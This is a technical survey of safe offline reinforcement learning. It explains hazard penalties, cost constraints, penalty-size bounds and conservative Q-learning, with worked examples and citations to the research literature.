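# Avoiding hazard regions in offline reinforcement learning: negative rewards, learned constraints and conservative value estimates

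## Hazards, datasets and what counts as safe

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which an agent learns how to act from numerical rewards. In its usual, online form, the agent acts in its environment, observes what follows and adjusts, often millions of times. In offline reinforcement learning, called batch reinforcement learning in older papers, the agent learns only from a fixed record of what other agents or people did. The task becomes harder when the environment contains hazard regions, which are sets of states that the agent should not enter, such as lava in a grid or a marked circle on a robot's floor. The agent must learn to avoid these regions without trying any actions itself.

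The worry about hazards grew out of the study of exploration, because an online agent learns that lava is bad by stepping into it. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (2016) treated this as a separate research problem, called safe exploration. Common exploration rules either occasionally pick a random action or treat untried actions as promising, and neither accounts for danger. A mistake that only loses points in a video game can crash a robot helicopter. Engineers can program the helicopter to climb whenever it gets too low, and the paper grants that such fixes work when only a few things can go wrong and the designers know all of them. Such fixes probably don't work for an agent that runs a power grid.

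A year later, *AI Safety Gridworlds* (Leike, Martic and colleagues, 2017) introduced small test environments for several such problems. In the lava world, the agent must cross a lava lake by a bridge to reach a goal worth +50, and loses one point per step. The test version shifts the bridge by one cell, so an agent that has only memorised its path walks into the lava. This tests what the agent does after training, but there was no limit on how often agents could fall into the lava during the million training steps.

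In the tutorial *Offline Reinforcement Learning*, Levine, Kumar and colleagues (2020) point out that even a fully trained treatment policy makes clinicians uneasy and that using a half-trained one on patients is out of the question, but that hospitals already hold long records of treatments and outcomes. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) makes the same case for robots, network controllers and drones. In *Batch Policy Learning under Constraints*, Le, Voloshin and Yue (2019) combined safety with learning from existing data. They sought a policy that meets stated constraints and is learned from old data alone, even when the policies that generated the data had violated those constraints. As far as they knew, nobody had studied that problem before.

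### States, policies and returns

The standard model of an environment is the Markov decision process, or MDP. It consists of a set of states, a set of actions, a probability $P(s' \mid s, a)$ of landing in state $s'$ after taking action $a$ in state $s$, a reward $r(s, a)$ for doing so, a distribution over starting states, and a discount factor $\gamma$ between 0 and 1. "Markov" means that the next state depends only on the present state and action, and not on how the agent got there. A policy $\pi(a \mid s)$ gives the probability of each action in each state. A trajectory is the sequence of states and actions in one episode, and its return is the discounted sum of its rewards:

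$$R = \sum_{t \ge 0} \gamma^t \, r(s_t, a_t).$$

The discount factor makes later rewards count for less. With $\gamma = 0.9$, a reward of 10 adds 10 to the return if it comes on the first step, 9 on the second and 8.1 on the third.

Most of the methods in this field rest on the Q-function. $Q^\pi(s, a)$ is the return to expect from taking action $a$ in state $s$ and following policy $\pi$ from then on. It satisfies the Bellman equation,

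$$Q^\pi(s, a) = r(s, a) + \gamma \, \mathbb{E}\left[ Q^\pi(s', a') \right],$$

where $s'$ is the next state and $a'$ the action that $\pi$ takes there. Q-learning, the oldest of the common algorithms, replaces the average over $a'$ with a maximum, so that the estimate describes the best available behaviour. In a small problem the Q-function is a table. In a large one it is a neural network, the reward critic, which training adjusts until the two sides of the equation roughly agree. The right-hand side contains the network's own estimate for the next state, so an error there becomes part of what the network learns here.

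### Four routes to a goal

A small example can show how most of the methods differ. Four routes lead from an agent's start state to a goal worth +10. The only other possible reward is a penalty $p$, given on the first step, for crossing a hazard region. The discount factor is 0.9.

| Route | Hazard region | Steps | Return | In the dataset |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Through | crosses one | 2 | $9 - p$ | yes |
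| Around | none | 4 | 7.29 | yes |
| Door | none | 3 | 8.1 | no |
| Ledge | crosses another | 2 | $9 - p$ | no |

An agent with perfect knowledge that wanted to avoid hazards would take Door. The learner has only a record of trips along Through and Around, so Door and Ledge are both just untried actions. For each method, the question is which of the four routes it chooses and why.

### Errors that a fixed dataset cannot correct

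An offline dataset is a fixed set of transitions $(s, a, r, s')$, sometimes with a cost attached to each. The policy or mixture of policies that produced it is called the behaviour policy, $\pi_\beta$. This policy is usually unknown, but it can be estimated by counting. Xu, Zhan and Zhu (2021), in *Constraints Penalized Q-learning for Safe Offline Reinforcement Learning*, estimate $\pi_\beta(a \mid s)$ as the number of times action $a$ appears in state $s$ in the dataset, divided by the number of times $s$ appears. The states and actions that the dataset covers form its support. An action is out-of-distribution in a given state if the dataset never or almost never contains it there. At the start state of the example, $\pi_\beta$ is zero for Door and for Ledge.

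A neural network still returns a number for every action, including those. Suppose the penalty is 5, so that Ledge is worth 4, but the network estimates it at 9.5. An online agent would try Ledge, collect −5 and then +10, and lower its estimate. *Regularized Behavior Value Estimation* (2021) describes this as a useful accident of online learning: the agent explores by choosing overrated actions more often, and the new data correct its estimates. An offline learner also prefers Ledge because of the overestimate, but it gets no new data, so the mistake shows up only when the policy is deployed.

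Two features of the algorithms make this worse than ordinary prediction error. First, the Q-learning update takes the maximum over all actions, and the largest of many uncertain estimates is disproportionately likely to be too high. Levine and colleagues point out that if the policy can produce an unfamiliar action to which the Q-function wrongly gives a large value, it will learn to do so. Second, the error spreads between states, because the inflated value of an action in the next state enters the training target for the present state, and from there the target for the state before. *Off-Policy Deep Reinforcement Learning without Exploration* (2018) named this extrapolation error, meaning error that enters a value estimate because the update relies on a state and action that are rare or missing in the data. Neural networks are also smooth, so raising the value of well-covered actions can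 raise the value of uncovered ones nearby, and *Regularized Behavior Value Estimation* warns of a loop in which overestimates lead to further overestimates.

Mistakes in the learned policy also compound. Levine and colleagues illustrate this with a result from imitation learning in which the learner gets unusually generous help: the correct action for every state in the dataset. Suppose it still errs with probability $\epsilon$ on states like those it has seen. Over an episode of $H$ steps, the best possible bound on its expected number of mistakes grows as $H^2 \epsilon$, because one mistake can carry it into unfamiliar states where it keeps making more. If the learner could visit states by following its own policy and get correct actions for those, the bound would grow only as $H \epsilon$. With 100 steps and a 1 percent error rate, the first bound allows about 100 mistakes, or one at every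 step, and the second allows about one in the whole episode. These are upper bounds, and real offline learners often do far better. Levine and colleagues also cite a robot-grasping system that learned good grasps from about 500,000 logged attempts, though further practice on the real robot improved it considerably.

The usual remedy is to distrust whatever the data do not cover. *Keep Doing What Worked* (2020) restricts the learned policy to actions within the data's support, because the Q-function cannot be trained elsewhere and may greatly overestimate values there. *From Static Policies to Adaptive Priors in Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2026) calls this kind of conservatism the dominant design principle of the field. It addresses only the danger of the unknown, so it keeps the agent off Ledge and Door but gives it no reason to avoid Through, which the dataset covers well. The agent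 can learn to avoid Through only if something in the data marks it as a hazard.

### Three ways to mark a hazard

The simplest way to mark a hazard region is with a penalty, a negative reward for being in or entering it. Any reinforcement learning algorithm can use such a penalty. However, the return then combines danger and delay in a single number. A return of 7, for example, may come from either a slow, safe route or a fast one that incurred a penalty of 2.

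A separate cost $c$ keeps them apart. Each transition records this cost alongside the reward, and it is zero when nothing is wrong and never negative. Liu, Guo and colleagues (2023) publish datasets in this form in *Datasets and Benchmarks for Offline Safe Reinforcement Learning*, and it has become the common format. They also observe that trajectories with high reward and high cost, such as Through, are tempting for an offline learner. A practical advantage of costs over penalties is that people can add them after the data is collected. Le and colleagues define a new safety cost from features already in an old record, then learn a policy that avoids behaviour common in that record.

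Penalties and costs are more closely related than they look. Wachi, Shen and Sui (2024), in *A Survey of Constraint Formulations in Safe Reinforcement Learning*, note that when reward and cost use the same discount factor, the value of their weighted sum is the weighted sum of their values. A penalty of $p$ per violation is therefore equivalent to a separate cost of 1 per violation, multiplied by $p$ and subtracted from the reward. A designer who uses a penalty has to choose $p$ before training, while one who keeps the cost separate can specify how much violation is acceptable and let the algorithm set the weight.

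The richest mark is a signed violation function $h(s)$, positive inside the hazard region and zero or negative outside it. Zheng, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Safe Offline Reinforcement Learning with Feasibility-Guided Diffusion Model*, relate it to the cost by

$$c(s) = \max(h(s), 0).$$

Let $h$ be the depth, in metres, of a robot's intrusion into a marked circle. A robot 0.3 metres inside has $h = 0.3$ and cost $c = 0.3$. A robot two metres outside has $h = -2$ and one a centimetre outside has $h = -0.01$, but both have $c = 0$, so the safety margin cannot be recovered from the cost alone. *Model-Based Proactive Cost Generation for Learning Safe Policies Offline* (2026) discards still more information by setting the cost to 1 wherever $h$ is positive, which gives a graze and a deep intrusion the same cost.

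Datasets rarely contain $h$, so researchers build a stand-in from the cost. Keswani, Kumar and colleagues (2026), in *Safe Offline Reinforcement Learning using Behavior Regularisation and Latent Feasibility Guidance*, follow Zheng and colleagues in setting $h = -1$ where the cost is zero and $h = 25$ where it is positive. This stand-in has the right sign but doesn't measure distance, so a state at the edge of the hazard gets the same −1 as a state far from it. The sign convention varies. In another of the gridworlds by Leike and colleagues, a robot that must not touch water receives its distance to the nearest water cell, so a positive number means safety.

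### Soft and hard constraints

An MDP with a cost function and a cost limit $l$ is a constrained Markov decision process, or CMDP. Its usual objective is

$$\max_\pi \; \mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_t \gamma^t r_t\Big] \quad \text{subject to} \quad \mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_t \gamma^t c_t\Big] \le l.$$

This constraint is soft because it only requires the total cost to stay within the limit on average. A hard constraint requires $h(s_t) \le 0$ at every step of every episode, so that the agent never enters a hazard region. Xu and colleagues draw this distinction and choose the soft version. Three years later, Zheng and colleagues wrote that every earlier offline method they knew of had also used soft constraints. Keswani and colleagues object that a limit on expected cost bounds violations in aggregate but does not address the violation at any particular state.

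*Safe on Average, Unsafe in the Tail* (Tetteh and Fleming, 2026) shows how much an average can hide, using two policies and a cost limit of 25. Skim cuts across the edge of a hazard region in every episode and incurs a cost of 10 each time. Plunge incurs no cost in 90 episodes out of 100 and a cost of 100 in each of the other 10. Both policies have an expected cost of 10, so a soft constraint does not distinguish them. Other definitions of safety do, but they differ on which policy is better.

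| Requirement | Skim | Plunge |
|---|---|---|
| Expected total cost at most 25 | met | met |
| Probability of ever entering the hazard at most 0.2 | broken | met |
| Total cost at most 25 in every episode | met | broken |
| Average cost of the worst tenth of episodes at most 25 | met | broken |
| No entry at any step | broken | broken |

Wachi and colleagues catalogue seven such formulations, which differ in whether the constraint applies to the whole episode or to each step, and in whether it must hold on average, with a given probability or with certainty. The choice should depend on how the hazard causes harm. If a single touch destroys the robot, Skim loses every robot and Plunge loses one in ten. If harm instead builds up with exposure, and does so more than proportionally, Plunge is worse.

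Cases like Plunge also arise in trained agents. Tetteh and Fleming ran five standard safe-learning algorithms on simulated robot navigation with a cost limit of 25, and measured both the mean cost and the mean over the worst tenth of episodes. On the task that all five shared, constrained policy optimisation had a mean cost of 19, but its worst tenth averaged 139. It also barely did the task, with a return of 2.9 against about 25 for the three best scorers, all of which exceeded the limit even on average. These agents trained online, with as much practice as they needed, so the result doesn't directly apply to offline learners. It does show that a mean cost under the limit doesn't rule out episodes far above it, and an offline learner has to estimate even that mean from data it didn't collect.

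A soft constraint can still be strict if its limit is low enough. If each step inside a hazard region has a cost of 1, with no discounting, the probability of ever entering is at most the expected number of steps inside. Wachi and colleagues use this inequality to connect the formulations. A limit of 0.05 on the expected total cost therefore keeps the chance of any entry at or below 5 percent. A limit of 25 doesn't restrict that chance, since a probability can't exceed 1. Much of the difference between soft and hard constraints in published work comes from the limits researchers choose.

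Zheng and colleagues explain why setting the limit to exactly zero is a poor way to turn a soft constraint into a hard one. The cost is never negative, so zero is the lowest possible expected cost, and a learned cost critic, the network that predicts future cost, almost never outputs exactly zero. Nearly every policy then looks unsafe. A critic trained on the signed function $h$ avoids this problem because its outputs can fall on either side of the limit. No choice of signal helps, however, if a robot sliding towards a hazard is already moving too fast to stop. No policy can satisfy a hard constraint from such a state, so a method that enforces one needs another rule for choosing actions there. The feasible region is the set of states from which some policy can still avoid the hazard forever.

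*A Review On Safe Reinforcement Learning Using Lyapunov and Barrier Functions* (2025) recommends hard constraints only when a single violation would be catastrophic, such as a collision or a breach of voltage limits in a power system. It notes that they require accurate models and reduce performance somewhat. It recommends soft constraints when the limit expresses a preference or the system can recover from a violation, such as going slightly too fast.

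With the penalty removed and a cost of 1 assigned to each hazard crossing on the first step, the best policy over the four routes depends on the constraint. A hard constraint allows only Around and Door, and Door has the higher return, at 8.1. Under a soft constraint with a limit of 0.5, the best policy for a learner that knows all four routes chooses Door or Through with equal probability, for an expected return of 8.55. A learner confined to the dataset, which does not include Door, can choose Around or Through with equal probability. Its expected return is 8.145, slightly more than Door's, and it meets the constraint even though it enters the hazard in half of its episodes on average.

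## Negative rewards for entering a hazard, and how large they must be

A penalty $p$ reduces the agent's reward from $r$ to $r - p$ whenever it enters a hazard region, and the agent maximises the return as usual. The designer only has to choose $p$, which engineers mostly do by trial and error. Several papers work out how large $p$ must be, which depends less on how bad the hazard is than on how much return the agent gives up by avoiding it.

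Take only the two routes that the dataset contains. Through returns $9 - p$ and Around returns 7.29, so the agent prefers Around when

$$9 - p < 7.29, \quad \text{that is, when } p > 1.71.$$

The agent crosses the hazard on every trip when the penalty is 1.70 and on none when it is 1.72. The threshold equals the return the agent loses by taking the best safe route it has learned instead of crossing the hazard. If it had learned about Door, it would lose only 0.9, so the penalty needed to keep it out of the hazard would be little more than half as large.

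The threshold also depends on the discount factor. Without the penalty, Through returns $10\gamma$ and Around returns $10\gamma^3$, so the threshold is $10(\gamma - \gamma^3)$. It is 0.20 for $\gamma = 0.99$ and 3.75 for $\gamma = 0.5$, where the extra steps of the longer route reduce its return more. A penalty that arrives later must also be larger. With $\gamma = 0.9$, a penalty ten steps after the crossing is discounted to 35 percent of its size, which raises the threshold from 1.71 to 4.9.

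### Bounds for tasks with too many routes to list

In a realistic task nobody can list the routes, so the designer needs a bound on the penalty that uses only coarse facts about the environment. Thomas, Luo and Ma (2022), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning by Imagining the Near Future*, derive one for deterministic environments. In their model the hazard is absorbing, so an agent that enters it never leaves, and it receives $-C$ at every step there. The main assumption is that failure comes at most $H$ steps after the action that makes it inevitable.

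The derivation compares the best case for an unsafe action with the worst case for a safe one. An unsafe action can earn the maximum reward $r_{\max}$ for $H$ steps and then $-C$ for ever, which adds up to at most

$$\frac{r_{\max}(1 - \gamma^H) - C\gamma^H}{1 - \gamma}.$$

A safe action lets the agent stay safe for ever, and at worst it earns the minimum reward $r_{\min}$ at every step, a total of $r_{\min}/(1-\gamma)$. The unsafe action is always worse if the first total is below the second, and rearranging gives

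$$C > \frac{r_{\max} - r_{\min}}{\gamma^H} - r_{\max}.$$

For rewards between 0 and 1, this requires $C$ above about 0.11 when $\gamma = 0.99$ and $H = 10$, but above about 193 when $\gamma = 0.9$ and $H = 50$. The first value is so small only because the agent receives the penalty at every step forever after entering the hazard. The equivalent one-time penalties on entry, $C/(1-\gamma)$, are about 10.6 and 1,930.

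Thomas and colleagues used the bound in an algorithm that learns a model of the environment and penalises unsafe states in short imagined rollouts. They tested it online on four simulated robots, where the hazard was mostly falling over. It achieved similar or better returns than the safe-learning methods they compared it with, and had only a fraction of the violations. A larger $C$ reduced violations but slowed the growth of reward.

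A more general result comes from Massiani, Heim and colleagues (2021), in *Safe Value Functions*. They prove that a finite sufficient penalty always exists if the environment is deterministic, rewards are bounded, the agent starts where it can still avoid failure, and some number $T_f$ bounds the time to failure once failure is unavoidable. Here the agent pays $p$ once, on failing. Above a threshold $p^\star$, every optimal policy is safe and also has the highest return of any safe policy. Larger penalties keep this property, since a safe policy never pays them. In discrete time,

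$$p^\star = \frac{1}{\gamma^{T_f}} \left[ R_U \, \frac{1 - \gamma^{T_f + 1}}{1 - \gamma} + \frac{R_{\text{out}} - R_{\text{in}}}{\gamma} - V_{\min} \right].$$

$R_U$ is the largest reward in states from which the agent can no longer avoid failure. $R_{\text{out}}$ is the largest reward for any step that ends outside the feasible region, and $R_{\text{in}}$ is the smallest reward for a step that keeps the agent inside it. $V_{\min}$ is the best safe policy's lowest value in the feasible region. The bracket therefore bounds what the agent could gain by giving up safety, and the factor in front compensates for the delay before the agent receives the penalty.

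That factor grows exponentially with the number of steps to failure, $T_f$. If we write $\gamma = e^{-1/\tau}$, where $\tau$ is roughly how many steps ahead the agent looks, the factor becomes $e^{T_f/\tau}$. An agent with $\gamma = 0.9$ looks about 9.5 steps ahead, so a failure 50 steps away multiplies the penalty by 194. With $\gamma = 0.99$ and a failure 10 steps away, the factor is only 1.1. This is why the two bounds above differ so much.

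Massiani and colleagues illustrate the formula with a robot on a shelf, whose badly designed reward is −1 per unit of time on the shelf and +1 per unit while falling. With their settings and $\tau = 1$, the penalty for breaking on the floor must be about 4.4 if the fall lasts one unit of time, and about 295 if it lasts five. A slower fall needs a larger penalty because the robot collects more reward on the way down and the penalty comes later, so it is discounted more. Massiani and colleagues advise penalising the earliest event that makes failure certain, which here is going over the edge. A longer horizon helps only partly, because the robot then also counts more of the negative reward from staying on the shelf.

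The penalty a task needs also depends on the rest of the reward function. For a simulated satellite that must not crash or drift out of radio range, any penalty above zero was enough when the reward was 1 for reaching the right orbit and 0 elsewhere. A denser reward, given near the right altitude whatever the satellite's speed, raised the required penalty to 111. Penalizing high speed and thrust instead raised it to 136. Designers add such terms to help the agent learn, but here they also made unsafe states more attractive or safe ones less so.

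### An agent that fails on purpose

Designers often give the agent a small penalty for every step to discourage dawdling. If entering the hazard ends the episode, it also ends these penalties. *ROSARL* (Nangue Tasse, Love and colleagues, 2023) gives a four-state example in which each step has a reward of −1, the goal is two steps away and an unsafe ending is one step away. If the unsafe ending carries no extra penalty, the agent heads for it, because a return of −1 is higher than −2. It heads for the goal only when the reward for the unsafe ending is below −2.

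Their general result concerns hazards that end the episode, without discounting, and allows random transitions. It calls a policy safe if it minimises the probability of an unsafe ending, so safety doesn't require that probability to be zero. Every optimal policy is safe if the reward for an unsafe ending is below

$$\bar{R}_{\min} = \min\left\{ R_{\min}, \; (R_{\min} - R_{\max}) \, \frac{D}{C} \right\}.$$

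$D$ is the longest expected time to the end of an episode, over all starting states and all policies that eventually finish. $C$, unrelated to the $C$ of Thomas and colleagues, measures how much the agent's choices affect its safety. It is in effect the smallest non-zero difference that changing the policy makes to the chance of ending safely. In the four-state example, $D = 2$ and $C = 1$, which gives −2.

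The formula is better read as giving a penalty that is large enough for any task rewards within the stated range. The paper presents it as the exact boundary, above which every optimal policy is unsafe, but that claim is too strong. No penalty is necessary where the safe route already earns the highest return. Even in the four-state example, the formula can give a larger penalty than necessary. If moves fail a quarter of the time, it gives −4, while comparing the two policies directly gives about −2.3.

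Since $D$ and $C$ are hard to measure, the algorithm estimates the penalty from the gap between the highest and lowest values it has seen or predicted. In a small lava grid, penalties that were too small led to unsafe policies, and large ones slowed learning. The estimated penalty was a reasonable compromise. On a harder simulated navigation task, the algorithm had far fewer failures than two constrained algorithms with a cost limit of zero, but its returns were lower.

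### Noise, accepted risk and hazards the agent can leave

When outcomes are random, a penalty affects the choice between routes through the difference in their risks. Suppose the agent slips into a hazard on 5 percent of trips along Around, and now crosses one on only 10 percent of trips along Through. The expected returns are $7.29 - 0.05p$ for Around and $9 - 0.1p$ for Through, so Around is better only if $p$ exceeds $1.71/0.05 = 34.2$, twenty times the earlier threshold. If the two risks differed by one percentage point, the threshold would be 171.

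A penalty can now also be too large if the agent has the option of staying where it is, with no reward and no risk. Once $p$ exceeds 145.8, Around has negative value and the agent stays put. In a sense the theory still holds, because staying put is the best policy that carries no risk, but it is rarely what the designer wanted. If no policy is free of risk, Massiani and colleagues expect penalties to harm performance, and they suggest a limit on risk instead.

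Thomas and colleagues sketch an extension of their bound to random environments but didn't test it. It compares an action whose risk is below $p$ (here a probability) with one that fails within $H$ steps with probability at least $q$, and it works only if $q\gamma^H > p$. Their definitions don't allow $q$ to exceed $p$, so the extension also requires assuming that the two risks are clearly different. The gap can be small with $\gamma = 0.99$ and $H = 10$, where a $p$ of 5 percent requires a $q$ above about 5.5 percent. With $\gamma = 0.9$ and $H = 50$, a $p$ of 0.5 percent requires a $q$ above about 97 percent.

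Making the penalty infinite doesn't help either. *The Weakest Link* (2026), a paper on training language models to reason, proves that if the penalty grows without limit, any policy whose value stays finite must be safe with probability 1. But if no policy can satisfy the constraint, every policy's value goes to minus infinity, and the values no longer rank a small risk above a large one.

A designer may also accept some risk. The soft constraint in the previous section allowed 0.5 crossings per trip on average, and the best policy over the dataset's routes split its trips evenly between Around and Through. No fixed penalty reliably produces that policy. With a penalty below 1.71 the agent always takes Through, and with a larger one it always takes Around. At exactly 1.71 both routes are worth 7.29, so every mixture of them is equally good. Massiani and colleagues give a similar example in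 which the best policy takes a risky action 10 percent of the time, and the only penalty that permits this policy also makes failing every time equally good.

Penalising only the excess over the limit avoids the tie. A theorem in *Central Path Proximal Policy Optimization* (2025) shows that, in convex problems, a penalty on the excess gives the same solutions as the constraint once its coefficient is larger than the Lagrange multiplier, which is the weight a constrained method would put on the cost. The multiplier is again 1.71 in the two-route problem, and any larger coefficient makes the even split the unique best policy. But the excess depends on a policy's average over many trips, so it can't be written into the rewards of individual steps.

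Hazards that the agent can leave again need larger penalties than those that end the episode. If the hazard on Through were absorbing, the agent would never reach the goal that way, and Around would be better with no penalty at all. The 1.71 is necessary only because the agent can cross the hazard and still collect its 10. Massiani and colleagues note that their theorem extends to such hazards with a higher threshold, and leave the derivation to the reader. The argument of Thomas and colleagues gives a version of it. An unsafe policy might earn $r_{\max}$ at every step for ever and pay $p$ only once, after $H$ steps, so it is enough that

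$$p > \frac{r_{\max} - r_{\min}}{(1 - \gamma)\,\gamma^H}.$$

With rewards between 0 and 1, $\gamma = 0.99$ and $H = 10$, the bound on a single penalty on entry rises from 10.6 to about 111, because the agent could still earn up to 100 after entering. A penalty for each step inside the hazard also gives the agent a reason to leave quickly, which a single penalty on entry does not.

### Why not simply choose a huge penalty?

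When values are stored exactly in a table, any penalty above the threshold works in a deterministic task with a safe solution, but when a neural network estimates the values, the penalty can also be too large. With $\gamma = 0.9$ and $H = 50$, ordinary values lie between 0 and 10, while the value on entering the hazard is about −1,930. A one percent error in the hazard value is about 19, which is more than the whole range of values the agent needs to distinguish good routes from bad ones. Training usually minimises squared error, so the few hazardous transitions dominate the loss, and the network may also spread their low values to safe states nearby.

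*CSPO* (2026) repeats the common criticisms that penalty methods in deep reinforcement learning often need large coefficients that differ from problem to problem, and that these coefficients can make gradients noisier and behaviour too cautious. Massiani and colleagues leave open whether any finite penalty guarantees safety when a neural network represents the values. They expect the smallest sufficient penalty to work best in practice, but it is also the hardest to find.

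Some popular algorithms add a bonus for randomness, called entropy, to the return, which weakens the guarantee in another way. The resulting policy gives every action some probability, including unsafe ones, so no finite penalty makes it perfectly safe. *Viability of Future Actions* (Massiani, von Rohr and colleagues, 2025) proves that a large enough penalty still makes the probability of unsafe actions as small as desired, and that above a finite threshold the policy's most likely action is safe. For a given penalty, however, a larger entropy bonus makes unsafe actions more likely. With $p = 5$, Around is worth 7.29 and Through is worth 4. Counting only the choice of route, an agent with an entropy weight of 1 takes Through on 3.6 percent of trips, and one with a weight of 5 takes it on 34 percent. Either agent would avoid Through if it always took its most likely action when deployed.

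The bonus also has a benefit. An agent rewarded for randomness tends to keep its distance from hazards, because the states next to them offer fewer safe actions. In tests on a simulated pendulum and a hopping robot, agents trained with a larger bonus avoided failure under stronger disturbances, though some of the hopping robots did so by standing still.

### Relabelling logged rewards

Designers can add penalties to a dataset after it has been collected, as they can costs. If they can test whether the next state $s'$ lies in a hazard region, they subtract $p$ from the reward of every transition that enters one and train as usual. They can reuse the same dataset with several definitions of the hazard and several values of $p$.

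Choosing $p$ is harder offline because the designer can't see what the policy does until it is deployed, and so can't keep raising the penalty until the agent stops entering the hazard, as is possible online. The formulas help only in part. The designer can read the smallest and largest rewards from the dataset, but not the longest possible delay before failure, because that is a worst case over all actions and the log contains only the actions somebody took. If the penalty is estimated from learned values, as Nangue Tasse and colleagues do, an overestimated action value could inflate it.

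One way around the delay is to penalise whole trajectories. Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Decoupled Guidance Diffusion for Adaptive Offline Safe Reinforcement Learning*, do this for a planner that generates stretches of trajectory and steers them towards a high predicted return. Before training the return predictor, they add a negative number $r_{\text{us}}$ to the return of every logged stretch that incurs a cost in its first few steps, the part that the agent would carry out before planning again. For stretches of $L$ steps they require

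$$r_{\text{us}} < \frac{(r_{\min} - r_{\max})(1 - \gamma^L)}{1 - \gamma},$$

which puts the best costly stretch below the worst clean one. With rewards between 0 and 1, $\gamma = 0.99$ and $L = 32$, the penalty has to exceed 27.5. There is no factor of $1/\gamma^H$, because the penalty applies to the whole return and discounting can't shrink it.

When Chen and colleagues removed the relabelling and steered strongly towards reward, the planner exceeded its cost limit. With relabelling it stayed within the limit, and treating more of the early steps as forbidden made it more cautious. The full method stayed within the limit on 36 of 38 benchmark tasks, but it also gives the planner the cost limit as an input. Removing that input also led to violations, so the relabelling alone does not explain the result.

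Relabelling, however, cannot penalise a hazard that no trajectory in the dataset enters. Suppose the network estimates Ledge at 8.5. Without a penalty, the agent takes Through, which is worth 9. With a penalty of 5 on every hazard, Through falls to 4, but Ledge stays at 8.5 because no transition in the dataset covers it. The agent now takes Ledge, whose true value is also 4, so the penalty has moved it from a hazard in the dataset to one outside it. A penalty of 5,000 would do the same unless the network treated the two routes as similar.

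*Feasibility-Aware Pessimistic Estimation* (Tao, Xiong and colleagues, 2025) tries to fill this gap by generating states and actions that the data lacks. It pushes the reward critic's average value for unsafe or unfamiliar state-action pairs below a threshold taken from the formula of Thomas and colleagues. The proof treats that threshold as a reward the agent receives at every step, but the algorithm applies it to the discounted sum of all future rewards. This matters when rewards are negative. With rewards between −1 and 0, $\gamma = 0.99$ and $H = 10$, the threshold is about −1.1, while a safe action can be worth as little as −100. An unsafe action can therefore fall below the threshold and still have a higher estimated value than a safe one. A threshold below $r_{\min}/(1-\gamma)$, enforced for each action rather than on average, would prevent this.

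Relabelling is also only as accurate as the test for hazards. If the designer has no such test, only some trips known to be safe, marking everything else as hazardous makes the hazard region look larger than it is. Unlabelled data mixes safe and unsafe transitions, so this marks many safe ones as dangerous, as Seo, Shyn and colleagues (2026) warn in *DexDICE*. For example, if the known-safe trips all followed Around, a later log of trips through Door would count as hazardous.

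If the operators who collected the data never entered a hazard, adding a penalty when relabelling the data changes no rewards, and the agent learns the same policy as it would without the penalty. Whether that policy is safe then depends on how the agent treats actions that are not in the data.

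## Conservative value estimates: avoiding what the data does not cover

Most offline algorithms use pessimism to avoid overrating actions that are missing from the data, which means they deliberately assign low values to whatever the data covers poorly. Pessimism keeps an agent away from hazards outside the data, but it can also lead the agent into hazards that the data covers well.

### How overestimates grow

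Each training step takes a logged transition $(s, a, r, s')$ and moves $Q(s, a)$ towards the target

$$r + \gamma \max_{a'} Q(s', a').$$

Because the maximum tends to pick an overrated action that the data never shows in $s'$, that action's error enters the target. Kumar, Tucker and colleagues (2019), in *Stabilizing Off-Policy Q-Learning via Bootstrapping Error Reduction*, bound the total error $\zeta_k$ after round $k$ of training by

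$$\zeta_k(s, a) \le \delta_k(s, a) + \gamma \max_{a'} \mathbb{E}\left[\zeta_{k-1}(s', a')\right],$$

where $\delta_k$ is the error that round $k$ adds.

The discount factor $\gamma$ shrinks old errors, but too little to stop the estimates from growing when the values of logged and unlogged actions rise together. Suppose the states along a long task look alike to the network, and its estimate for some unlogged action is always 15 percent above its estimate for the logged one. With $\gamma = 0.9$, and ignoring the reward, each round multiplies the estimate by $0.9 \times 1.15 = 1.035$, so it grows without limit. With $\gamma = 0.99$, an excess of just over 1 percent is enough to cause this.

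Kumar, Tucker and colleagues saw this when they trained a standard online algorithm on expert data from a simulated running robot. The learned policy's returns were negative while its estimated values were enormous. A larger dataset didn't help, which makes sense because more data from the expert still lacks the same actions. In *Conservative Q-Learning for Offline Reinforcement Learning*, Kumar, Zhou and colleagues (2020) tested the common safeguard of training several Q-functions and using the lowest estimate. On three datasets from a hopping robot, two Q-functions still overestimated the policy's value by between 3.7 million and 26 trillion. With twenty Q-functions, the errors were still between about 2,500 and 885,000.

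Some early remedies restricted the actions that could enter the target. *Off-Policy Deep Reinforcement Learning without Exploration* trained a generative model to propose actions like those in the data and let the agent choose among them. Kumar, Tucker and colleagues objected that requiring a policy to stay close to the behaviour policy is stricter than necessary, since a policy that must resemble a nearly random one will itself be nearly random. Their algorithm requires only that the policy's actions lie within the data's support.

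### Conservative Q-learning

Conservative Q-learning (CQL) leaves the policy free and changes the Q-function instead. Kumar and colleagues add two terms to the usual training loss:

$$\min_Q \; \alpha \Big( \mathbb{E}_{s \sim D,\, a \sim \mu}[Q(s,a)] - \mathbb{E}_{(s,a) \sim D}[Q(s,a)] \Big) + \tfrac{1}{2}\, \mathbb{E}_{D}\Big[\big(Q(s,a) - \text{target}\big)^2\Big].$$

The first term lowers the values of actions drawn from a distribution $\mu$, which gives more weight to actions with high current values, so the value of an overrated action falls fastest. The second raises the values of logged actions, and $\alpha$ sets the strength of both terms. The last term is the ordinary Bellman error. The main version in the experiments replaces the first term with $\log \sum_a \exp Q(s,a)$, a smooth approximation of the maximum.

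When a table stores the values, setting the derivative to zero gives

$$Q(s,a) = \text{target} - \alpha \left( \frac{\mu(a \mid s)}{\pi_\beta(a \mid s)} - 1 \right).$$

Suppose 80 percent of the logged trips take one action and 20 percent another, and the learned policy, which $\mu$ matches, picks each action half the time. The common action's value is then $0.375\alpha$ too high and the rare one's is $1.5\alpha$ too low. Averaged over the policy's choices, the estimate is $0.5625\alpha$ too low. CQL therefore gives a lower bound on the policy's value, though not on every action's value. Without the second term, every action's estimate would be a lower bound, but the average would be $1.5625\alpha$ too low. On one of the hopping-robot datasets, CQL underestimated the policy's value by 7.5, and the version without the second term underestimated it by 157.

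The bound holds if $\alpha$ is large enough to outweigh sampling error, and the required $\alpha$ shrinks as the data grows. The proof also assumes that every action appears in the data at least occasionally. If an action never appears, the formula divides by zero, and in a table the action's value would keep falling without limit. In a neural network, only the weights it shares with other values and the length of training limit the fall. Kumar and colleagues prove versions of the bound for linear and some neural-network Q-functions, and leave a full analysis of deep networks open.

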